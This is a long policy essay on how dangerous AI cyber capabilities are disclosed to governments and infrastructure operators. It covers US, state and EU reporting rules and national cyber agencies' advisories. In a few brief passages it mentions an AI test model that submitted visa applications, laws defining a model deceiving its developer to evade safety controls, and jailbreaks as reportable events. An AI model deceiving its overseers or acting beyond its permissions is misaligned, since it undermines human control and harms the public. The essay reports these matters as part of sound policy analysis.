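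Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials first develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

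The 30 days are the government's head start on the trusted partners, and the order does not set how long the partners should have before everyone else. A developer could follow the text by giving the government 30 days and then releasing the model to the partners and the public a day apart, but the partners would then have almost no time to repair anything.

Every step is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". He also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. These welcome provisions are aimed at the organisations that Glasswing's selection test excluded, but they leave CISA a lot of discretion over what to provide. Trump also put CISA and two other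 agencies in charge of designing the benchmark and the framework, though CISA didn't get Mythos Preview until about a week after he signed the order.

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. They met the deadline, a White House official told the press two days later, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the same official said the White House felt no duty to publicize a document simply because it was unclassified. Staff went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies that were not invited remained uninformed. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

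Some of the private framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", so a developer would have trouble telling whether its next model was covered.

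According to leaked details, officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, since AISI's April range results turned out to describe a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners had. But it also shortens the warning, because a developer may see an alarming result in an early version weeks before it has anything ready to launch.

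The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These include the models that worry US officials most, from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American scheme was never likely to get early access to those. Operators therefore cannot count on 30 days of government testing before every dangerous model is released, since an attacker could use an open-weight model that no government had seen in advance.

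### The October task force

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 4 October, Trump unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

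The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations, among others. That is close to CISA's job, yet Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that the plans do not include CISA. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, one of them cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

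The task force's most relevant project is a reporting system through which AI companies would give the government early warnings. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and "other issues" as the things companies should report. The named items are all events that have already gone wrong, so a capability finding, such as a test in which a new model takes over a simulated network, would have to fit under "other issues". The task force's first case was also an incident, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

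The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding". A company that reported late would therefore risk little beyond the government's anger.

### The cryptography findings

By the time the task force met, Anthropic and OpenAI were already privately sharing news of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They also said there was no immediate threat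 to the public.

These weaknesses are harder to deal with than the hole in FreeBSD because they are in the underlying mathematics, which no patch can fix. Operators have to replace the encryption with newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. This can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but are rushing to do it in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will need longer than these companies, and it heard the news months after they did.

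In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

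The public phase went badly. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, though independent cryptographers judged it impractical. On Wednesday the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for the move to quantum-resistant encryption to be sped up immediately. Anyone following the news could reasonably have concluded that both the old encryption and its replacement were failing. The two sets of findings were unrelated, but the companies did not say so until Saturday.

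Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply. An official eventually assured the public that people did not need to hoard food.

Operators also had to work out whether the advice was for them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the NSA addressed its guidance mainly to the people who run the government's most sensitive networks, and to their contractors. The NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. A bank that uses the same methods had good reason to read the guidance closely, but little way of knowing how urgently to act, since nobody would tell it what the weaknesses were.

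Anthropic had handled similar research differently in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help and let other cryptographers check the work. The later weaknesses affect encryption that people rely on now, which is a good reason to withhold the methods. But withholding them also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, even though the joint statement describes repeated attempts to break a system as the way cryptography earns trust.

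### Arguments for and against closed channels

Anthropic argues that telling some defenders first lets them repair the most critical software before less careful developers catch up. Some evidence supports this. By the day of the Mythos announcement, maintainers had patched the flaws that Anthropic chose as its main examples, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

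Secrecy may also deny help to rival states, since China would not need to steal the encryption methods if they were published. VandeHei called the handling of the findings "smart, proactive thinking". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, disagrees with one part of that approach, arguing that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, restricting access to a finding may gain time, but pausing the research that produces such findings mainly leaves defenders knowing less.

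Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules for AI, objected to the framework being unpublished, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge whose decisions people can see and question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

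Thierer's complaint has looked stronger since VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei gave no names or dates, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had good reasons. But a developer that withdraws a model because the NSA objects is not taking part in a purely voluntary scheme, whatever the order says about licensing.

There is a strong case for keeping the details of an attack secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rules for early disclosure secret. Classifying a benchmark has some justification, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to fall just below it. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how the government picks its trusted partners or how much notice they get before the public, and this information would help operators plan a good deal better.

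Publishing the names of members would help too. Anthropic's April and June announcements name only the eleven launch partners, out of about 200 organisations. A hospital that wants to know whether its patient-records vendor has used Mythos Preview to search its code has to ask the vendor, which may not answer.

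## What developers must report by law

The White House framework for early access is voluntary, so binding duties to report come from two American states and the European Union. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable AI models, while its Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. The short deadlines in these laws start after something has gone wrong. A developer whose model breaks into a simulated power company during a test has much lighter reporting duties, because the test harmed nobody.

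Both state laws apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. If a smaller training run produces a model with the same hacking skill as a frontier model, the developer doesn't have to report on that model to either state. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

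### Duties to report incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". These incidents include theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The only incident that developers must report even if no one is harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

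These definitions exclude a lot. If a thief copies a model but hasn't yet hurt anyone with it, California's incident duty doesn't apply, even though operators may have just run out of warning time. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so an autonomous attack that blacked out a small town for a day probably wouldn't qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which probably excludes a ransomware attack on a hospital if a criminal gang steered the model through it.

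The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, uses the same definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | May send it to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
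| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | May send it to other government bodies |
| EU AI Act, under its Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Code sets no duty to pass it on |
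| Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Must share it with teams in other countries where the product is available |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

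The state laws may not last in this form. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, the National Law Review reported, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of those required by their own laws. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might not.

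In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The reporting deadlines are in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission (2025) published the code's safety chapter in July 2025. Developers that sign and follow the code can expect regulators to treat them as complying with the Act. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models a year later, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

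The Code is stricter than SB 53 about stolen models. It treats the theft of a model as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The first report on any incident must also include any recommendations the developer has for the authorities, which could save a cyber agency some time in drafting its advice. A developer doesn't have to file an incident report for a "near miss", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, though it may have to update its risk report on the model.

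### Flaws that attackers are already using

The Cyber Resilience Act has the strongest rules for passing reports on. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) says that before the Act, companies disclosed software flaws mainly through voluntary schemes. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report through a single online platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the first national team to receive a report must share it "without delay" with its counterparts in every country where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, for an exploited flaw, file a final report within 14 days of the release of a fix.

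In exceptional cases, a national team may delay sharing reports for cybersecurity reasons. This is sensible because many reports will arrive before a patch exists. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the resulting register of unfixed flaws would be an "extraordinary target" for attackers.

The duty covers products already on the market, including those a manufacturer no longer supports (Jones Day, 2026). But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. The reporting period starts when they learn of an exploited flaw, even from a news story, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. TechTarget adds that the duty excludes flaws that manufacturers patch before anyone exploits them.

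If Mythos Preview finds a security flaw in a company's software and writes a working attack on it in Anthropic's laboratory, this Act does not require the company to report the flaw unless a real attacker exploits it. The Act also does not cover the model's ability to write such attacks, because that ability is not a flaw in anyone's product.

### Duties to report test results

| Law | What the developer must provide | Deadline | Recipient | Passing it on |
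|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | On or before deployment | The public | Already public |
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No express power |
| RAISE Act | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | May send it to other government bodies |
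| EU Code | Model Report, with all test results relevant to systemic risk | By the time the model goes on the market | AI Office | The Code sets no duty to pass it on |

The state laws require summaries only from large developers. They can put the public summary in a system card. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. This description resembles METR's published redaction statements, except that the developer writes it.

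The quarterly summaries are the closest either state comes to requiring early notice, but neither law sets minimum content for them. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and reports from employees, but that power does not cover the summaries. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know". New York's law is better in this respect because the office that receives the summaries belongs to the department that wrote to financial firms about AI cyber threats in May. A finding could in principle reach a bank supervisor within the same department.

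The EU's Model Report is by far the most detailed. A signatory must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test and, where possible, how the scores compare with human scores. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. With this information, a regulator could spot a misleading scoring rule that was not clear from a system card. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

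Under the Code, the AI Office is to keep these reports confidential, and signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Office may also have had too few staff to read the reports. In July 2025, the experts who led the Code's drafting wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development. They called for a safety unit of 100 staff in the same statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

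### A simulated attack on a utility

In a hypothetical case, a large developer finds on 4 January 2027 that an unreleased model can take over a simulated electricity company from start to finish. The developer is based in California, does business in New York and has signed the EU Code. Its staff already use the model in their work, and the developer plans to release it to the public on 1 July.

None of the duties to report incidents applies. The attack took place on a simulated network, so it injured nobody and did not exploit any real customer's equipment. The model also did not deceive its developer.

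If the developer reports quarterly, its summaries reach California and New York by the end of March. They must cover catastrophic risk from the company's *internal* use of the model, but the danger to a real utility comes mainly from outsiders who might steal the model or misuse it after release. The developer could truthfully report that its own use is safe because staff watch the model closely, and never mention the simulated utility. If it does mention the test, New York may alert other government bodies, such as the state's utility regulator. California's officials would first have to work out whether their law lets them do the same.

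The developer doesn't have to give the AI Office the result until the model goes on the market. The Office might get a hint earlier, because the developer's report on its current model has to outline how more advanced models may differ from it. The Office can also ask signatories for detailed test results, but it would need some reason to ask.

On 1 July, 178 days after the test, the developer must publish its summary of catastrophic risks. If the summary includes the result, a security manager at the utility could then read about it. By that time anyone could be using the model, with only the developer's safeguards to prevent misuse. If the developer had kept the model for its own staff, it would never have had to publish anything about the model, and the utility might never have learned of the result.

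The news could get out sooner in two ways. Suppose the developer gave the model in February to a company that makes control software for utilities. If that company used it to search its own code, this would probably count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish its summary in February. (Access mainly for evaluating the model doesn't count.)

Alternatively, an employee responsible for assessing these risks could go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general may forward an employee's report to the federal government, so the finding could reach more of the government through a complaint against the company than through the company's own summary.

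### The 2024 proposal for a coordinator

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that Congress require developers to report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator. They define "dual-use" capabilities as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Some of these capabilities, but not all, can also help defenders. In the paper's cyber scenario, a developer discovers a dangerous capability partway through training and reports it before releasing anything.

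The coordinator would be an office with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each report would list the tests the developer ran, the results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model.

For each type of threat, a lead agency would run a working group of other agencies, companies and civil society organisations. The coordinator could send a report to the whole group at once. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, with offices from the Energy and Treasury departments in its group. After receiving the report about the simulated utility, CISA would check the result with its own tests and, if alarmed, take it to the National Security Council. The agencies responsible for each sector would then work with the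 developer, using the model to find flaws in that sector's systems.

O'Brien and colleagues also wanted a common scale of urgency, modelled on one CISA uses for software flaws, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". A busy official could respond to "Act" much faster than to a success rate of 3 in 10.

The objections are mostly practical, and O'Brien and colleagues raise many of them themselves. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets, or that a candid report will damage their reputation or prompt regulators to act against them. The proposal would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests and shield reporting companies from liability. That should help, but legal protections can't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an office that holds every developer's most alarming results.

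Vague definitions are also a problem. Companies that feared punishment for not reporting might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might decide that their results didn't qualify. Clear thresholds would help, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators had not agreed on any. Some of their interviewees also worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss small improvements that accumulate steadily. In the early years most reports would come from five to ten companies, so I expect a competent staff of 15 could handle a fair amount of ambiguity.

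A private ISAC for AI could do some of this work instead. It could start without new legislation and might hire more easily. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government office because the reports would be so sensitive, and because an ISAC covering every kind of AI risk might receive too many reports to act quickly.

The proposal is least developed at the last step. It details which agencies should sit in each working group but has little on how a warning would get from those groups to thousands of separate utilities, many of which have nobody cleared to read secret material.

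Governments have since built several parts of this system but have not connected them. CAISI now tests unreleased models, and California protects employees who report dangers. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no law that did so. Trump has since cancelled the federal reporting requirement that existed at the time. Its legal basis was already doubtful, because it rested on a power that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry.

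No American office does the coordinator's whole job. The clearinghouse Trump ordered in June deals with software flaws, and the early-warning system his task force is building seems designed mainly for incidents. CISA, the proposed lead for cyber threats, had to wait 64 days for Mythos Preview. States can warn operators on their own initiative, as California did in an April bulletin, but they can't count on developers to tell them about a new capability first.

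New York's RAISE Act lets the new office it creates consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The office could try to require developers to report serious capability findings within 72 hours, as they already must for incidents, without a new law.

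## How national cyber agencies turn findings into public advice

None of these laws guarantees that a national cyber agency will hear about a dangerous test result before the public does. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several agencies had to base their advice on the company's posts. They wrote it quickly, mostly by repeating recommendations they had made for years. By the autumn, attackers were using AI against real networks, and the agencies could give much more specific advice.

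### What the agencies had to go on

Australia responded within two days. On 9 April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that houses the country's cyber security centre, published guidance for businesses and government. The guidance reported no tests by the agency and described Mythos Preview mainly in Anthropic's terms, attributing the claims to the company. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) two weeks later, but it still relied on Anthropic's report.

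Other agencies missed evidence that was already public. In its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) of 16 April, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre wrote that nobody had yet evaluated the model independently, although two British ministers had cited such an evaluation the day before. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center published its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), 12 days after the Isle of Man statement. It listed only Anthropic, the news agency Reuters and two security companies, Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, as sources. At one point it repeated Palo Alto Networks' account of what Anthropic had said.

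Britain had better evidence because AISI is part of its government. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from ministers to business leaders, cited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, although AISI's estimate, published four weeks later, was 4.7 months. AISI also works directly with Britain's NCSC, and the two wrote a joint post on using AI for defence, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

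The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) had a different route to the evidence. It disclosed in June that it was taking part in Project Glasswing and dealing directly with AI vendors. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave no source when it wrote, in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours. It added that there were no signs of misuse, but this was only mildly reassuring because Anthropic had restricted the best-known of these models to a few dozen organisations.

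### Who approves the wording

Outsiders can see only part of how agencies approve a notice. Six senior officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement of 22 June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The American signatories came from CISA and the NSA, which both had Mythos Preview by then, but the statement names no model and cites no test. It doesn't cite classified sources either, as CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* points out. A text that six agencies must all accept tends to lose detail, so the vagueness doesn't prove that they had no further evidence.

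A White House executive order directs American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). In August the agencies were still writing "AI", but CISA's alert of 30 November used "SI". Most people take superintelligence to mean AI far beyond human ability, so a hospital manager reading the alert could easily imagine something much more powerful than the tools based on large language models that CISA was describing.

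The White House may also decide what agencies say after publication. When five agencies issued a joint advisory in August, several referred questions about it to the White House and the NSA, neither of which replied in time (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

Companies can also influence the advice. In a later update, the Australian Signals Directorate explained "harnesses", the software that assigns tasks to one or more AI models and checks their work. It thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for their consultation. Four of the five harnesses it described came from those companies. The companies know their own tools best, but they also benefit from the publicity. Because the update acknowledges them, readers can at least take that into account.

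Agencies also choose whether to name the model. A notice that leaves out the name stays current longer, but a security manager can't look up the tests it is based on. American agencies name products freely and add a disclaimer that naming a product is not an endorsement.

### How the notices reach people

The agencies posted most of these notices on their public websites. California's is labeled TLP:CLEAR, which allows unlimited sharing, but it also carries a warning not to release the document to the public without approval. A cautious recipient might well not forward it.

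Britain made more effort to reach people who never visit such websites. Ministers addressed business leaders directly, and Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had a letter in the *Financial Times* at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, repeated the message to operators it supervises in its *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*.

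In the United States, CISA emails its notices to subscribers. It sent its alert dated 30 November the next morning. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel promoted the bureau's six-step defence programme on X that day. Local news outlets also pass on notices, though not always quickly. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced an FBI notice for readers in Kansas six days after the bureau released it.

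### The responses by date

The table shows some of the main responses to the 7 April announcement. Its entry for Britain's NCSC comes from The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Issuer | Evidence cited | Model named? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 2 | Australian Signals Directorate | Anthropic's posts; an earlier OpenAI warning | Yes | Patch every day, reduce exposure to the internet, use AI to check code |
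| 15 April | 8 | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | No source given | No | Fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems, require a second login check, disconnect poorly protected test systems |
| 15 April | 8 | Kendall and Jarvis, UK | AISI's tests | Yes | Discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate, join a free alert service |
| 16 April | 9 | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Anthropic's article | Yes | Patch without delay, keep an inventory of systems, rehearse for incidents |
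| 23 April | 16 | New Zealand's NCSC | Anthropic's report | Yes | Question the security team, patch often, divide up networks |
| 28 April | 21 | California Cybersecurity Integration Center | Anthropic, two security companies, Reuters | Yes | Secure logins now, speed up patching within 30 to 90 days |
| 30 April | 23 | Australian Signals Directorate | AISI's tests; Mozilla's results | Yes | The same basics, plus practised incident plans |
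| 1 May | 24 | UK NCSC | None in The Record's account | Not in that account | Prepare for a rush of software updates |
| 22 June | 76 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | None | No | Reduce exposure, patch faster, replace old systems, control access, rehearse |

Australia's two days is close to the shortest possible delay between disclosure and usable advice (d2). The Directorate could act that quickly because its notice mostly pointed readers to existing advice, in its security manual and its "Essential Eight" list of protective measures. New advice would have taken longer to produce.

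Australia also revised its advice when better evidence became available. By 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate was reporting that Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack in some attempts, and that the simulated network had no active defenders. (Its update on harnesses dates this revision to 8 May, which would make the delay 31 days.) The Directorate published further guidance on the threats from frontier models on 5 August. Publishing early and revising a few weeks later seems better than rushing out a single notice or waiting 76 days for a joint statement, provided readers of the first version hear about the second.

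### The same advice as before

Almost all of these notices recommend the same few familiar measures: installing updates, limiting who can log in, taking unnecessary systems off the internet, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest (segmentation). The Five Eyes cyber security agencies described their recommendations as "not new, but … now urgent", and Kendall and Jarvis said theirs were the same measures that the government recommended against traditional threats.

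The agencies reason that AI finds more flaws, and finds them faster, but that the flaws are of familiar kinds and so are the fixes. Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. This was about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted work had found, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, but none belonged to a new class. Australia's Department of Home Affairs went further and told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

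Test results supported this reasoning better in April than they do now. The Directorate wrote that Mythos Preview had often failed to make progress in segmented or more complex networks. Thirteen days later, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the industrial range. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra beat a range with stronger security controls in every attempt. Irregular still saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The basics are therefore still worth doing, but an organisation that has done only half of them is less safe than it was in the spring.

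CyberScoop complained that, despite the fear about the new models, the guidance was largely the same as it had been for decades. An operator that ignored the basics can't reasonably object to hearing them again, but a hospital that has been trying to patch faster for years and lacks the staff has a much stronger case. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center acknowledged that public bodies patch slowly because shutting down their systems can seriously affect the public. It then told them to reduce their patching times within 90 days, without explaining how to do that safely, and left support for "under-resourced organizations" to its longer-term actions.

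Some of the advice changed, and the agencies disagree about what to patch first. In April the Australian Signals Directorate suggested applying every update, however minor, because attackers can combine several small flaws into a serious attack. It also told organisations to reconsider how long they spend testing updates before installing them. CISA recommends starting with the highest-risk flaws. The FBI's December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), recommends first removing any weakness on a path to critical systems, whatever its severity rating.

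For a small team, the FBI's approach is the most useful. It accepts the Australian point that minor flaws can matter, but also gives the team somewhere to start. The Australian approach suits organisations that can install updates automatically and recover quickly if one goes wrong. In a hospital, though, an untested update could disable equipment just as an attacker could.

New Zealand contributed a list of questions for executives, including how their organisation would cope if it had to patch more often. A board can ask this without knowing anything about AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* covers AI agents inside an organisation and recommends that systems check an agent's permissions every time it requests something new.

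On 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, warned of a "patch wave", in which AI would uncover so many old flaws that updates would arrive in a rush. In June, Microsoft released a record 206 patches in its monthly update, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. The warning had given security managers about a month to arrange extra staff or longer maintenance windows.

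### "Not years, it is months"

The most quoted line of the June statement was "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies did not say what would happen within months. In the preceding sentence, they anticipated that the leading models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. CyberScoop took the line to mean that the public would have access to advanced hacking capabilities within the year. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, connected it to China matching American models. An operator would plan differently for each of these interpretations.

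The public's access depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. CyberScoop put the usual lag at 6 to 8 months, without citing a study, and IAPS separately put the lag for Chinese models at about seven months. Counted from 7 April, a lag of 6 to 8 months would end between 7 October and 7 December. When the Five Eyes statement came out, 31% to 42% of that time had already passed.

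A lag in months can be converted into a gap in ability. Suppose that the longest task the best models can complete doubles every T months, and that open models follow the same path L months later. The leaders can then handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With AISI's February estimate of T = 4.7 months, a lag of 6 months gives a factor of 2.4, and a lag of 8 months gives 3.3. With the older estimate of T = 8 months, the same lags give 1.7 and 2.0. Faster progress widens the gap between the leaders and the followers, even if the lag in months stays the same. The wider gap helps defenders who have access to the leading models, but it does little for a small utility without access, because each new open model still makes the utility's attackers more capable.

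Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. By 30 April, researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws, and the Australian Signals Directorate concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers would trail by many months. Finding a flaw is much less than completing a 32-step attack, but the Directorate later added that a good harness could help mid-tier models achieve results comparable with the best. Another possible shortcut is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

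The June warning proved largely correct. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex, an openly released tool that can turn any large language model into an attack system, appeared in August. Attackers began using it that month. Its developer removed it in October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

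These attacks don't show that criminals had matched Mythos Preview. As CISA observed, attackers with tools like Artex target the same flaws as before, whereas Mythos Preview stood out for finding flaws that nobody knew about. One possible exception is Amazon's report that Chinese hackers used a similar tool, Cairn, allegedly to discover an unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). An operator who took "months" to mean that AI-assisted attacks would soon become common was right to hurry, since waiting for an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have left them unprepared in August.

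### Advisories about real attacks

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued an advisory that an engineer could act on the same day. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) concerned programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. It reported that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts and were looking for controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later.

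The agencies named five families of Siemens controllers and the six most targeted sectors, including energy and water. They told owners to list every such controller, compare its software with a clean backup, and block a specific network port at the firewall. They also described warning signs, such as connections at odd hours and configuration changes without a matching work order.

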